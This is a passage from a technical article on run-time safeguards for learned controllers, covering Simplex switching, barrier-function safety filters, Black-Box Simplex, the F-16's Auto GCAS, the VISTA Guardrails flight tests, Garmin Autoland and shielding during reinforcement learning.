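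Even a correct filter can leave a machine stuck. Suppose a robot's target is directly behind a pillar, and its primary controller always steers straight for the target. Near the pillar, the safe command closest to the controller's may be to stop, so the robot stays there permanently. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) explains that a filter doesn't generally preserve the primary controller's ability to settle at its goal. When an obstacle makes a hole in the safe set, designers can at best hope for a single unwanted resting point that is unstable, so that a slight disturbance frees the machine. In worse cases there are several, and some attract the machine from nearby. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) also studies filtered machines that circle endlessly or move away without bound.

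Engineers can verify a filter's safety without examining the primary controller. But whether the machine will still do its job depends on the particular combination of primary controller and h, so they have to study the two together. They would need to repeat that study after retraining a network.

### Comparing the two

| | Simplex | Safety filter |
|---|---|---|
| Change of command | Sudden and complete | Gradual, adjustable through k |
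| Chatter | Common near the edge without a rule for handing control back | Little in theory, more with noisy sensors |
| Computing at each check | One prediction and one test | An optimisation problem |
| Needed beforehand | A safe set and a backup controller that keeps the machine in it | A valid h and a model of how commands change it |

These entries assume that engineers have computed the safe set beforehand. If the monitor simulates recoveries instead, both designs need more computation. The filter needs more than Simplex does because it must also calculate how a small change in the current state would alter each point of the recovery.

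Sources disagree about whether filters eliminate chatter. Hobbs and colleagues write that they do, since a filter's output varies smoothly with the state. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, by Jäger and colleagues, lists chatter among the main drawbacks of filters, because small fluctuations near the edge can switch the constraint on and off repeatedly and wear out the motors. Both can be right, because the filter's output is smooth if the measurements are, but near the edge it can amplify their noise. In the wall model with k = 4, at a speed of 0.1, an error of 0.01 in the measured position changes the highest permitted acceleration by 0.4, a fifth of the car's range.

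The optimisation is quick to solve when the command enters the equations of motion linearly, as it does for the car. Jäger and colleagues warn that for other machines it's hard to guarantee that the computer will find an answer in time. There may also be no answer if the brakes are weaker than the model assumes or if two rules conflict. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller for these cases, so using a filter doesn't always save the work of designing one.

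Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, built both switching and filtering designs for a simulated spacecraft approaching another. The main rule is a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft gets closer, from 4.3 m/s at a kilometre to about 0.6 m/s at 100 metres and 0.2 m/s at contact. The paper describes switching as simpler and computationally efficient, and filtering as smoother and less intrusive. The more advanced filters are hard to program by hand, according to *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025), whose team wrote a Python toolkit for building them.

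Simplex suits a machine that has little computing power and seldom needs to recover, provided there is an obvious way to do so, such as stopping. A filter is better for a machine that often works close to its limits. The Robotarium's operators use a filter because a full stop whenever two robots came close would ruin the experiments.

Some designers mix the commands of the two controllers and give the backup more weight as the machine nears the edge of its safe region. This avoids a sudden change, but mixing two sensible commands can produce a bad one. If the primary controller steers left around a tree and the backup steers right, the average command sends the machine straight into it. Jäger and colleagues consider such designs difficult to prove safe.

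Bansal and colleagues add a step that any of these designs could use. When the monitor rejects a command, it sends the learned controller the limits that the command broke and requests another. If the second command passes the same check, the machine carries it out, and otherwise the safeguard overrides it. The guarantee is as strong as before because every command still has to pass the check. But the extra attempt takes time, so the monitor has to start it early enough that the safeguard can still act if the second command fails.

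### Handing control back

The rocking car shows the weakness of an unlatched safeguard. A latched safeguard needs a release condition, such as a fixed time, a particular machine state or a human operator's decision.

A common remedy for chatter is to use two thresholds, so that the primary controller regains control only when the machine is much safer than it was when the backup took over. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested this on a pendulum that balances upright on the end of a motor-driven arm. The primary controller was a small neural network with 128 neurons in its hidden layer, trained in simulation, and the backup was a conventional controller. The monitor calculated an instability index, which is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of the region from which the backup can certainly recover it. The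 backup took over when the index reached 1 and handed control back only after the index fell below 0.1.

When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability. The backup took over, steadied the pendulum and returned control to the network. The network ran under Linux, which gives no firm guarantee of timing, so the monitor also switched to the backup if the network's answer was late. In 10,000 measurements, the longest round trip to the network took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available.

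To save computing time, Nesti and colleagues left out the prediction in step 2 and checked only the pendulum's current state. They relied on the calculated region being much smaller than the true one. They had no failures in extensive experiments, but they advise other designers to include the prediction.

Two thresholds work for the pendulum because its backup steadily reduces the index. They wouldn't work for the car in the wall model, where full braking keeps the margin constant. A more natural rule for the car is to hold the brakes until it stops. If the primary controller still commands full acceleration then, the car will start towards the wall again.

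A release condition based only on the machine's state can't show whether the primary controller is working again, so designers often involve a person for serious interventions. In Nesti and colleagues' second experiment, a neural network drove a small rover along a corridor. The safeguard limited the rover's speed to 1.5 or 1 m/s when an obstacle entered one of two outer zones around it, and triggered a stop when an obstacle entered the innermost zone. An operator then had to acknowledge the stop before the network could drive again. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the safeguard triggered a stop within a tenth of a second.

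To imitate a cyber-attack, the team doubled the network's speed commands, which normally stay below 1 m/s. The outer zones held the speed down, and the rover finished the course without an emergency stop. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the simulated attack removed the 1 m/s limit that the team had relied on to justify small zones at the rover's sides. They had tested the front zones at the rover's top speed of about 3 m/s, but kept the side zones small because larger ones would have caused many unnecessary stops in the two-metre-wide corridor.

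Dunlap and colleagues propose a sequence of temporary and lasting interventions for spacecraft. Plan A is the primary controller. Plan B is an unlatched safeguard, which may step in often and briefly. Plan C puts a backup controller in charge until a specified condition is met, and is used if Plan B is insufficient, a fault undermines it or an operator wants to investigate. The backup might take the spacecraft into a parking orbit around its neighbour that it can hold without using fuel. Plan D acts at once to prevent the loss of the spacecraft, for example by turning it towards the sun to maintain power.

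### When recoveries conflict

A machine that faces several dangers may need several recoveries, and it can need two of them at once. Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways for an aircraft to handle this. In the first, the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture, each danger has its own monitor and recovery, and the decision logic responds to the most critical danger first, as a pilot would. Engineers can verify, add or upgrade each part separately. The decision logic is the hardest part to get right, and it can still allow the geofence violation described earlier.

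The Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System accounts for the ground and other aircraft together. When another aircraft approaches at low altitude, the system rules out every avoiding manoeuvre that would fly the aircraft into the ground and chooses from the rest. This gives better recoveries but greatly increases cost and development time.

If the designers keep the recoveries separate, they should rank dangers by how much harm each would do as well as how soon it would happen. Crossing a geofence over an empty field may be acceptable when the alternative is hitting a hill. If crossing it over a crowd is not acceptable, the designers have to move the geofence's trigger threshold inwards to leave room for a climb.

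A safety filter needs a ranking too. Suppose a wall ahead requires u to be at most −0.5, while a truck close behind requires it to be at least −0.2. No command satisfies both, so the optimisation has no solution. If avoiding the wall ranks higher, the designers can make that constraint absolute and let the filter violate the other constraint by as little as possible, which gives u = −0.5.

Several recoveries may also be available for the same danger. According to Hobbs and colleagues, one popular approach is to wait until only one manoeuvre would still work and then carry it out. On a dry road, the car from the stopping calculation needed 23.25 metres to stop from 15 m/s. With the same 0.3-second delay, it needs only about 18 metres to clear the obstacle if it can swerve two metres sideways at 5 m/s². A safeguard that waits for the swerve gives the primary controller about five more metres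 in which to act. But if a cyclist then appears alongside and blocks the swerve, the car no longer has room to stop.

A recovery can also cause harm. For example, when a robot is physically attached to another machine, a sudden movement could damage both. Hobbs and colleagues suggest a separate monitor that checks for such conditions and blocks the recovery the safeguard has calculated.

### Several backups on a real robot

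Jäger and colleagues used two backups for a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within a metre of its path. The slower backup, which drove at 1 m/s, could recover from a wider range of positions and headings than the faster one, which drove at 1.5 m/s. The monitor accepted a command if either backup could recover from the predicted state. During a recovery, the safeguard could change to a faster backup but never to a slower one, which limited the number of changes and so prevented chatter. It handed control back once the robot was inside a small region around the path where the backup was certain to be stable.

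The team first simulated the robot with the same equations they had used to compute the safe sets. In every run, the primary controller steered the wrong way for three seconds. The robot never strayed more than 0.982 metres from its path in 4,000 runs, although the monitor checked only one step (0.05 seconds) ahead. With both backups available, the primary controller stayed in control until the robot was on average 0.44 metres off its path, compared with 0.41 metres with only one of the backups and 0.39 metres with only the other.

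Predicting one step ahead was far too little on the real robot, whose wheels slipped and whose motors took time to respond. The team repeated the steering fault on circular tracks and had the monitor predict farther ahead.

| Prediction time | Largest distance from the path |
|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.68 m |

At half a second, each backup kept the robot within the limit when used alone, but the robot exceeded it when the two were combined and the safeguard went straight to the faster one. Adding a second backup can therefore cause a failure that neither backup causes by itself.

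With a prediction time of 0.75 seconds, there were 70 interventions and no violations. By the formula for test records, the odds of another 70 interventions without a violation are only even. The team found this prediction time by trial, so the proof for the idealised robot doesn't cover it. The longer prediction adds a safety margin for everything the model left out, but the margin hasn't been proven large enough.

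In the final test, a neural network trained to imitate a human driver steered the robot around an urban track, with a prediction time of 0.6 seconds. It needed about one intervention in each of three runs, not counting some at the start and finish that the team attributed to breaks in the path. The longest intervention lasted 1.05 seconds, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path. Over 81,749 decisions on the circular tracks, the monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at most, out of the 50 available.

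### A backup that nobody has verified

Ordinary Simplex depends on a backup controller that engineers have proved safe, and for a complicated machine they may not be able to build one. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement. Their backup can be a neural network, and it can be wrong. At every check, the system goes through these steps:

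1. The primary controller proposes a command.
2. The backup makes a plan that begins with that command and continues with a recovery.
3. The monitor simulates the plan. If the machine would obey the rules throughout and could safely repeat the last command forever, the monitor stores the plan in place of the old one.
4. If the plan fails the test, or the simulation isn't finished in time, the monitor keeps the old plan.
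5. The machine carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the monitor deletes that command from the plan.

The system must start with a safe plan. After that, it always has one, because the rest of a safe plan is still safe once the machine has carried out the first command, and only another safe plan can replace it. If both controllers fail at the same time, the machine follows the last safe plan.

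A monitor that rejected every new plan would also be safe, but useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove that the primary controller stays in command throughout, provided that all its commands are recoverable, that the backup finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and that the monitor accepts every safe plan. A poor backup can cause unnecessary interventions but not accidents.

They tested the design in simulations of F-16 fighter jets. The aircraft started evenly spaced around a circle, at the same height, and flew towards the centre at 807 feet per second. The primary controller sent each one straight across, which would have caused a collision. The backup used neural networks based on ACAS Xu, which was designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft. The first stored plan had every aircraft circle clockwise forever, and the monitor required them to stay at least 1,500 feet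 apart. For comparison, the team also let the networks override the primary controller without checking their plans.

| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks unchecked | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With three aircraft, the unchecked networks let them get closer together than even the usual 500-foot limit for a near miss. With four, the networks kept the aircraft safely apart but turned them much farther off course than necessary. Black-Box Simplex let the aircraft fly closer to their direct routes. With 15, the aircraft went around one another as if at a roundabout, although nobody had programmed them to.

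A separation only half a foot above the limit is acceptable when the model is exact, as it was in these simulations. On a real aircraft, the monitor would have to calculate reachable sets that allow for wind and sensor error. Mehmood and colleagues did this in about two milliseconds for a simpler problem, seven simulated robots crossing a circle. But the robots' equations are linear, unlike those of an F-16.

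The main drawback of the design is the computing time it needs. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. If it handled 15 aircraft one after another, it could simulate only about the next seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions, while crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. When the monitor runs out of time, the aircraft are still safe because they follow the stored plan. But if that happens at every check, they never cross and keep circling until someone intervenes.

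## Automatic recovery in aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), the fighter-jet safeguard from the earlier examples, is a Simplex design that has flown on US Air Force F-16s since autumn 2014. The pilot is the primary controller, and the backup is a single fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it out of a dive.

### The rescue of May 2016

On 5 May 2016 (the date given in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor*), a student pilot from an allied country was training in an F-16 over Arizona. Hobbs and colleagues report that he passed out from the force of a turn at nearly 9 g and more than 400 knots, and that the turn became a dive in which the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds.

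The instructor, watching from another aircraft, called "two recover" over the radio as the student's jet passed 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. A recorded voice in the cockpit called "altitude" just above 11,000 feet and "pull up" at around 8,000, but the student was unconscious and could not respond. At about the time of the instructor's third call, Auto GCAS took over, levelled the wings and pulled up. The jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It had been losing more than 900 feet a second on average, a rate at which it would fall 3,000 feet in about three seconds. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder himself.

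### Prediction, pull-up and release

Auto GCAS continually predicts the path the jet would follow if the recovery began now. It compares this path with the profile of the terrain ahead, raised by a safety buffer, and starts the recovery when the two meet. According to AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that developed Auto GCAS with Lockheed Martin, the system relies on GPS and a digital terrain database.

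The recovery itself is a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull, in which the wings produce five times the lift needed for level flight. For a rough idea of the height this takes, assume that the speed V stays constant and that the full 5 g is available as soon as the wings are level. A jet diving at an angle γ then loses

(V²/g) · ln((5 − cos γ)/4)

before it is flying level. At 250 m/s (about 490 knots) and 45 degrees, that is 450 metres. If the roll takes a second, the jet loses another 177 metres before the pull begins, so the last moment to act comes about 630 metres above the ground.

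Engineers can verify a single manoeuvre thoroughly before use, and it takes little computing in flight. It also matches pilots' training, and Hobbs and colleagues report that this made pilots view the system much more favourably. But a jet in a narrow valley might have room to turn and not to climb, and Auto GCAS would not make the turn. This limitation matters more for aircraft that climb poorly. Experimental versions for small drones and cargo aircraft choose from three or more manoeuvres.

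Auto GCAS holds the manoeuvre only until the jet's course clears the terrain, then returns control to the pilot.

### Why preventing collisions comes third

The designers of the collision avoidance system ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. Hobbs and colleagues write that this order was critical to the system's acceptance.

Safety is also a reason to rank avoiding harm above preventing collisions. Real danger is rare, so even a little harm in ordinary flight could outweigh the crashes prevented. The ranking determines what the system does when requirements conflict. For example, if the system predicts a collision but the equipment supporting that prediction is faulty, it must not act.

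The requirements bar the automatic manoeuvre in several situations. The reasons in the table are the likely ones.

| Situation | Why a sudden pull-up would be wrong |
|---|---|
| Refuelling in flight | The jet could hit the tanker |
| Landing | Every normal landing path meets the ground |
| Speed too low | The wings cannot produce 5 g |
| Angle of attack too high (wings steeply tilted to the airflow) | Pulling harder could stall the wings |
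| Fault in a supporting subsystem | The jet could pull the wrong way |

The speed condition exists because lift grows with the square of speed. A 5 g pull needs at least √5, or about 2.2, times the lowest speed at which the jet can fly level. Below that speed, Auto GCAS can't perform its recovery and has to alert the pilot that it can't.

Each of these conditions leaves a gap in the protection. For instance, a pilot who becomes disoriented while approaching a runway may get no help. The designers accepted such missed detections so that the system would not itself endanger the aircraft.

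The pilot can also interrupt a recovery, start one by hand or turn the system off. The system must announce when a recovery starts and ends. It must also record data about each recovery so that investigators can later judge whether it was needed.

### The 1.5-second criterion

Pilots would consider an automatic recovery a nuisance if it began while they still meant to pull up themselves. To avoid this, the designers had to find out how close to the ground an alert pilot is willing to fly.

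"Time available" measures how close an aircraft is to the point where a recovery would just scrape the ground. It is zero at that point and increases with height above it. In a 1995 study that Hobbs and colleagues describe, pilots flew towards the ground at various dive angles, bank angles, speeds and g loads, and started an aggressive recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. After each run, they rated the timing, their own anxiety and how aggressive the recovery was. The results led to a criterion of 1.5 seconds. If Auto GCAS acts with less than 1.5 seconds available, an alert pilot would already have acted, so the recovery doesn't count as a nuisance.

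In the 45-degree dive above, the jet descends 177 metres a second, so the recovery has to begin within a narrow window, the 265 metres above the last safe point. In a 5-degree dive at the same speed, the jet descends only 22 metres a second and the window is 33 metres high. If the terrain map or the measured altitude were wrong by more than that, the recovery could come too early or too late. A larger buffer would protect against late recoveries but make the system intervene too early in every shallow dive. The requirement for accurate terrain data is therefore listed under "do not interfere", although it also serves safety.

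Pilots can choose between two levels of protection because different kinds of flying need different buffers. The "norm" mode has adequate buffers for most flights. The "min" mode uses smaller buffers for low-level flying, where the normal ones would cause unwanted recoveries, but it gives less protection.

The designers took nuisances so seriously because pilots could turn the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false fly-up, a pull-up with no ground in the way, would probably lead pilots to do so. Hobbs and colleagues nevertheless credit the off switch with increasing trust. They also cite research showing that people tend to assume at first that a machine is perfect, then lose trust quickly when it makes a mistake.

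### Aircraft and pilots saved

Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014, while AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Neither of these two main counts is dated. A news report, EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’*, adds three F-22s to the 12 F-16s. The pilot of one of the F-22s became disoriented over Alaska in June 2020.

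Neither official count of saves includes the number of equipped jets that hit the ground anyway, so the counts can't be used to calculate a success rate. AFRL states that the system can prevent 98 per cent of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground, but the number of saves neither confirms nor contradicts this claim about capability. Counting an event as a save also requires judging what would have happened otherwise. There is little doubt in the 2016 case, but a pilot who is only distracted might have looked up in time.

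The test record is more complete. Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic fly-ups without a failure over 103 flights, ending in autumn 2010. By the formula for test records, this record alone gives a 90% chance that about the next 185 fly-ups would also occur without a failure.

Even the lower count is a considerable achievement, because such crashes account for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air Force statistics cited by Lockheed Martin. In 2001, according to Air Force Reserve Command, test pilot Major Aaron George and photographer Judson Brohmer died in the crash of a jet without the system. The commander of George's old squadron believes a fly-up could have saved them. The system entered service on the F-35 in 2019. In September 2026, Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reported that the Navy would begin fitting it to two more types of jet.

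### From a human pilot to a learned one

All these saves were of jets flown by human pilots. Part of the record depends on having a person in the cockpit. The rest should carry over to a learned controller, because the prediction and the pull-up depend on the jet's motion and the shape of the ground, regardless of what caused the dive.

When a subsystem fails and Auto GCAS disengages, a human pilot can still look out of the window. A learned controller may get its position from the same GPS receiver and terrain map as the safeguard. A fault that disables the safeguard could then also give the controller wrong data, with no pilot to notice the error.

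A learned controller might also need rescuing far more often. If the recovery fails once in 1,000 attempts, 12 rescues would have an almost 99 per cent chance of all succeeding, and the system would look perfect. But if a network flew so close to the ground that it needed 12,000 rescues, about 12 would fail.

Handing back control after the recovery is also difficult. The student pilot woke up, but a network that had misread its instruments might put the aircraft into another dive as soon as it regained control.

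In some respects a learned controller is easier to guard than a human pilot. It has no comfort threshold, and designers needn't let it turn the recovery system off. They could make the buffers larger than a pilot would tolerate, as long as the aircraft could still do its job.

Overriding a learned controller may also undo something useful it was doing. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) compared two safeguards for learned controllers that keep small drones apart when satellite navigation is unreliable. Both calculated the same worst-case estimate of the drones' positions. The first safeguard used this estimate to restrict the controller's commands, one step at a time, and did not measurably improve safety. The second fed the estimate to the controller in place of its usual readings, and near midair collisions fell by 90 per cent.

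According to the paper, this happened because the controllers had learned in training to resolve conflicts over several steps, and the restrictions interrupted these manoeuvres. Correcting the inputs preserved the manoeuvres, but safety then depends on the learned controller responding well. The result is stronger evidence against a one-step filter in crowded airspace than against a complete recovery such as the Auto GCAS pull-up.

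### Guardrails on the VISTA F-16

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* reports flight tests in September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 whose computers can imitate other aircraft. Over five flights and 14 tests, a human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on g load, altitude and position while a safeguard called Guardrails enforced them. Such a pilot is a better stand-in for a faulty network than one who wants to stay safe. To the research team's knowledge, the tests were the first use of a barrier-function method on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft.

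Guardrails simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, to find how much margin h remains before recovery becomes impossible. It then blends the pilot's command with the backup's:

u = (1 − λ) · u_pilot + λ · u_backup, where λ = e^(−βh).

Far from the limits, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has control. At the edge of the safe set, where h is 0, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. The constant β sets how late control shifts to the backup. Suppose the pilot commands a roll of 40 degrees a second towards a forbidden area, and the backup commands 10 degrees a second away from it. When λ is 0.5, the jet still rolls towards the area at 15 degrees a second. When λ is 0.9, it rolls away at 5 degrees a second.

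A blended command can still be a bad one, as in the example of the machine and the tree, but the backup takes over completely before the aircraft can leave the safe set. The paper proves that this keeps the aircraft in the safe set for the simplified model of the jet. Blending also takes less computation than an optimising filter would for a model with eight quantities.

| Limit | What the pilot did | Result |
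|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | Exceeded the limit by fractions of a g |
| Floor at 18,700 feet, ceiling at 22,700 | Tried to fly through both | Stayed within the limits, bobbing gently near them |
| Geofence | Flew straight at it, then tried to roll into it for about 25 seconds | Turned parallel to the fence and stayed on the permitted side |
| Geofence, floor and g load together | Attacked the limits several times in ten minutes | Kept to the fence and floor, with slight g overshoots |

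The g overshoots occurred because Guardrails capped only the commanded load, and the real jet responded less smoothly than the model. Setting the cap below the true limit would probably have prevented them. The bobbing occurred because the blend shifted control back and forth between a pilot pushing down and a backup pushing up. A sharper change in λ would have reduced it, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some control near the limits. Guardrails also began to act relatively far above the floor.

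The limits affect one another, so combining them takes care. A level turn at bank angle φ requires a load factor of 1/cos φ, which is 2 g at 60 degrees and about 3.9 g at 75 degrees, the steepest bank in these tests. The 4 g limit therefore allows level turns only slightly steeper than 75 degrees. At 200 m/s, the turn radius is about 2.4 kilometres at 60 degrees and 1.1 kilometres at 75, so a lower g limit would force the safeguard to start turning much farther from the fence.

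The paper counts all 14 tests as successes. The pilot's deliberate attacks make them more informative than 14 ordinary flights, but the formula for test records gives only even odds that another 14 would all succeed. Mistakes would have done little harm, because the floor was far above the real ground and the fence was a line on a map. The model also assumed constant speed and no wind, while the jet lost speed rapidly in some tests. A jet that slows too much may be unable to make the turn its safety depends on, and the team suggests adding limits on pitch and angle of attack.

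### Learned controllers in the air

Learned controllers have flown the same aircraft. DARPA trained them in billions of simulated dogfights for its Air Combat Evolution programme and first flew them on VISTA in December 2022. DARPA (2023) reports that the flights had no major problems but differed in some ways from simulation, and that a safety pilot was on board to take control if necessary.

In 2023 the programme moved on to dogfights against F-16s flown by human pilots. According to AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other, and the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the two pilots on board never had to take control from the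 AI in the run-up to the dogfights. The simulations at first had no rule against overloading the airframe, and the team added one before the live flights.

Breaking Defense (2024) reports that fail-safes were in place and, citing a DARPA video, that the jet never broke human norms for safe flight. This is good evidence about the learned controllers but weak evidence about the fail-safes. The flights tested the fail-safes only if they had to act, and the published accounts don't mention whether or how often that happened.

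The more formal version of the method has come close to such a test. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) analyses the safety of a planned flight in which a network would fly as wingman, with run-time assurance to prevent collisions and keep it inside a geofence. The plan included a safety pilot ready to take over and separate tests with a scripted controller, which can be programmed to challenge the safeguard. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) adds a safety filter to a network trained by reinforcement learning. In simulation, after some tuning, the filter kept a detailed model of VISTA within its limits.

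Tests on small drones have gone further. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) used drones in place of spacecraft to demonstrate trained networks under a safeguard that enforced limits on position and velocity. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026), a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, commanded real drones. When a script, rather than the language model, sent a target 30 metres outside the geofence, the software rejected it, and the drone held its position and later landed normally. In the one real-aircraft trial in which someone gave the language model a malicious instruction, the model itself refused, so the trial did not test the geofence.

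None of these accounts describes a safeguard saving a full-size aircraft in flight from a learned controller's mistake. The closest is the taxiing demonstration, where the aircraft could stop because it was on the ground.

### When the fallback has to land

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* describes earlier tests in which the backup for a quadrotor drone brought it from more than 100 km/h to a stop in the air, short of a geofence. The F-16 could not stop in the air, so it had to turn around, and at the end of the turn it was still moving at full speed and somebody still had to fly it.

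| Machine | Recovery | State afterwards | What must happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevator | Clamps grip the rails | Standing still | Nothing urgent |
| Car | Brakes | Standing still | Nothing urgent, unless it is in traffic |
| Four-rotor drone | Stops in the air | Hovering | Landing before the battery runs out |
| F-16 with Auto GCAS | Rolls level and pulls up | Flying clear of the ground | The pilot takes over at once |
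| Light aircraft with emergency autoland | Flies to an airport and lands | Standing on a runway | Someone clears the runway |

An aircraft can circle at a safe height only until its fuel runs out. If nobody on board can fly, a complete fallback therefore has to land the aircraft.

Garmin's Autoland can take over and land a light aircraft or small business jet. A pilot or passenger can start it with a button, and it starts by itself if the cabin loses pressure or the pilot doesn't touch the controls for a set time. It chooses an airport, flies there and broadcasts its plans over the radio. Near the runway it lowers the flaps and landing gear, and after touchdown it brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines. Autoland has to handle terrain, weather, runways and other traffic for perhaps half an hour, while the ground-collision avoidance system Auto GCAS has to handle only terrain, for a few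 seconds.

Garmin's Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that a twin-engine King Air with two pilots and no passengers was climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado, when the cabin suddenly lost pressure. The pilots put on their oxygen masks. Autoland engaged automatically, chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and announced that it would land in 19 minutes. The aircraft flew a wide circle and landed safely.

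Both pilots were conscious throughout. The operator said they left the system in control because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and didn't know why pressurization had failed. The landing shows that Autoland can handle a real flight in bad conditions, although two capable pilots were monitoring it and were ready to take over.

The flight also exposed a weakness in Autoland's radio messages. After detecting a loss of pressure, the system repeatedly broadcast the most likely consequence, "pilot incapacitation", although the pilots were not incapacitated. One of them spoke briefly on the emergency frequency, but the tower treated the King Air as an aircraft without a radio and closed the airport to other traffic. This was reasonable given what the controllers knew, though a message naming the pressure failure would have given them more information.

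The operator described Garmin Autoland as all-or-nothing. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* confirms that the pilots could switch it off. However, they couldn't keep its navigation and take back the other functions. Guardrails shares control with the pilot more gently, which works only while a competent pilot is available.

Autoland has since spread quickly. In September 2026, American and European regulators approved it for the PC-12 PRO (Ryan, 2026, *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*). American regulators also approved it that month for the Epic E1000 AX, in which passengers can start it from several places in the cabin (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Certifies Garmin Autoland for Epic E1000 AX*). By October, more than 2,500 aircraft had it, but Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, reports only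 one recorded activation in a real emergency. If that record is the only evidence, the odds that the next activation will succeed are even. Regulators first certified Autoland in May 2020, more than five years before that landing, so their confidence had to come from evidence gathered before any emergency.

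## Training and updating a learned controller under a safeguard

In reinforcement learning, a program tries commands, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts itself to earn more reward. Nobody tells it the right command, so it has to try many bad ones to learn that they are bad.

Exploration that is harmless in a video game can be dangerous on a physical machine. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, give the example of an industrial robot arm that could damage itself or injure a nearby worker while learning to place objects. Developers therefore do most training in simulation. But a controller trained in simulation may perform badly on the real machine, and any further training on that machine needs a safeguard that works before the controller has learned to be safe.

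### Shielding

Shielding blocks or replaces a learner's unsafe commands while it learns. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two places to put the shield. A *preemptive* shield comes before the learner and gives it a list of safe commands to choose from. A *post-posed* shield comes after the learner and overwrites only unsafe commands.

*Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) describes how a computer can build a shield automatically from a formal safety rule and a model of everything in the surroundings that affects safety. The computer treats the problem as a game that the machine loses if it ever breaks the rule, and the shield allows every command after which the machine can still avoid losing. This method suits machines with a limited number of distinct states. Simplex designs and safety filters do the same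 job for continuous positions and speeds. All of these safeguards protect the machine only while they are in use.

When a command's outcome depends partly on chance, a shield can block commands whose probability of staying safe is below a threshold. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this with a simulated agent that can slip into lava. The shielded agents earned high rewards early in training, with only a few violations. An unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but broke the safety rule throughout training. A good reward therefore isn't evidence that a learner has become safe.

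### What the learner records after an intervention

In the wall model with k = 1, the safety filter allows u up to −0.5 when the car is at x₁ = −1 with a speed of 1. The learner might request full acceleration (1), a steady speed (0) or gentle braking (−0.4), but in each case the car brakes at −0.5 and the learner receives the same reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this action aliasing. If the learner records its own requests, full acceleration towards the wall will appear as good as braking in its data.

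Developers can avoid this by recording either the corrected command or the requested one with a penalty. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) compared the two methods on a simulated pendulum that a network had to keep upright, using two learning algorithms and a million training steps for each. It then tested the networks without a safeguard from 1,000 starting positions.

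The networks trained on corrected commands failed every test, on average after about 15 of the 500 steps. Each issued a command from which the backup could not have recovered. The networks trained with the penalty never issued such a command. The corrected data contained only safe commands, so the networks trained on it had no examples of what to avoid.

Hamilton and colleagues found that the result also depends on the learning algorithm. They tested PPO, which learns from the commands its current version chooses, and SAC, which reuses older experience and explores more. When run without the safeguard on another simulated pendulum, PPO networks trained on corrected commands lasted about 65 of 200 steps, while SAC networks trained the same way lasted all 200.

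### Does the controller come to depend on its safeguard?

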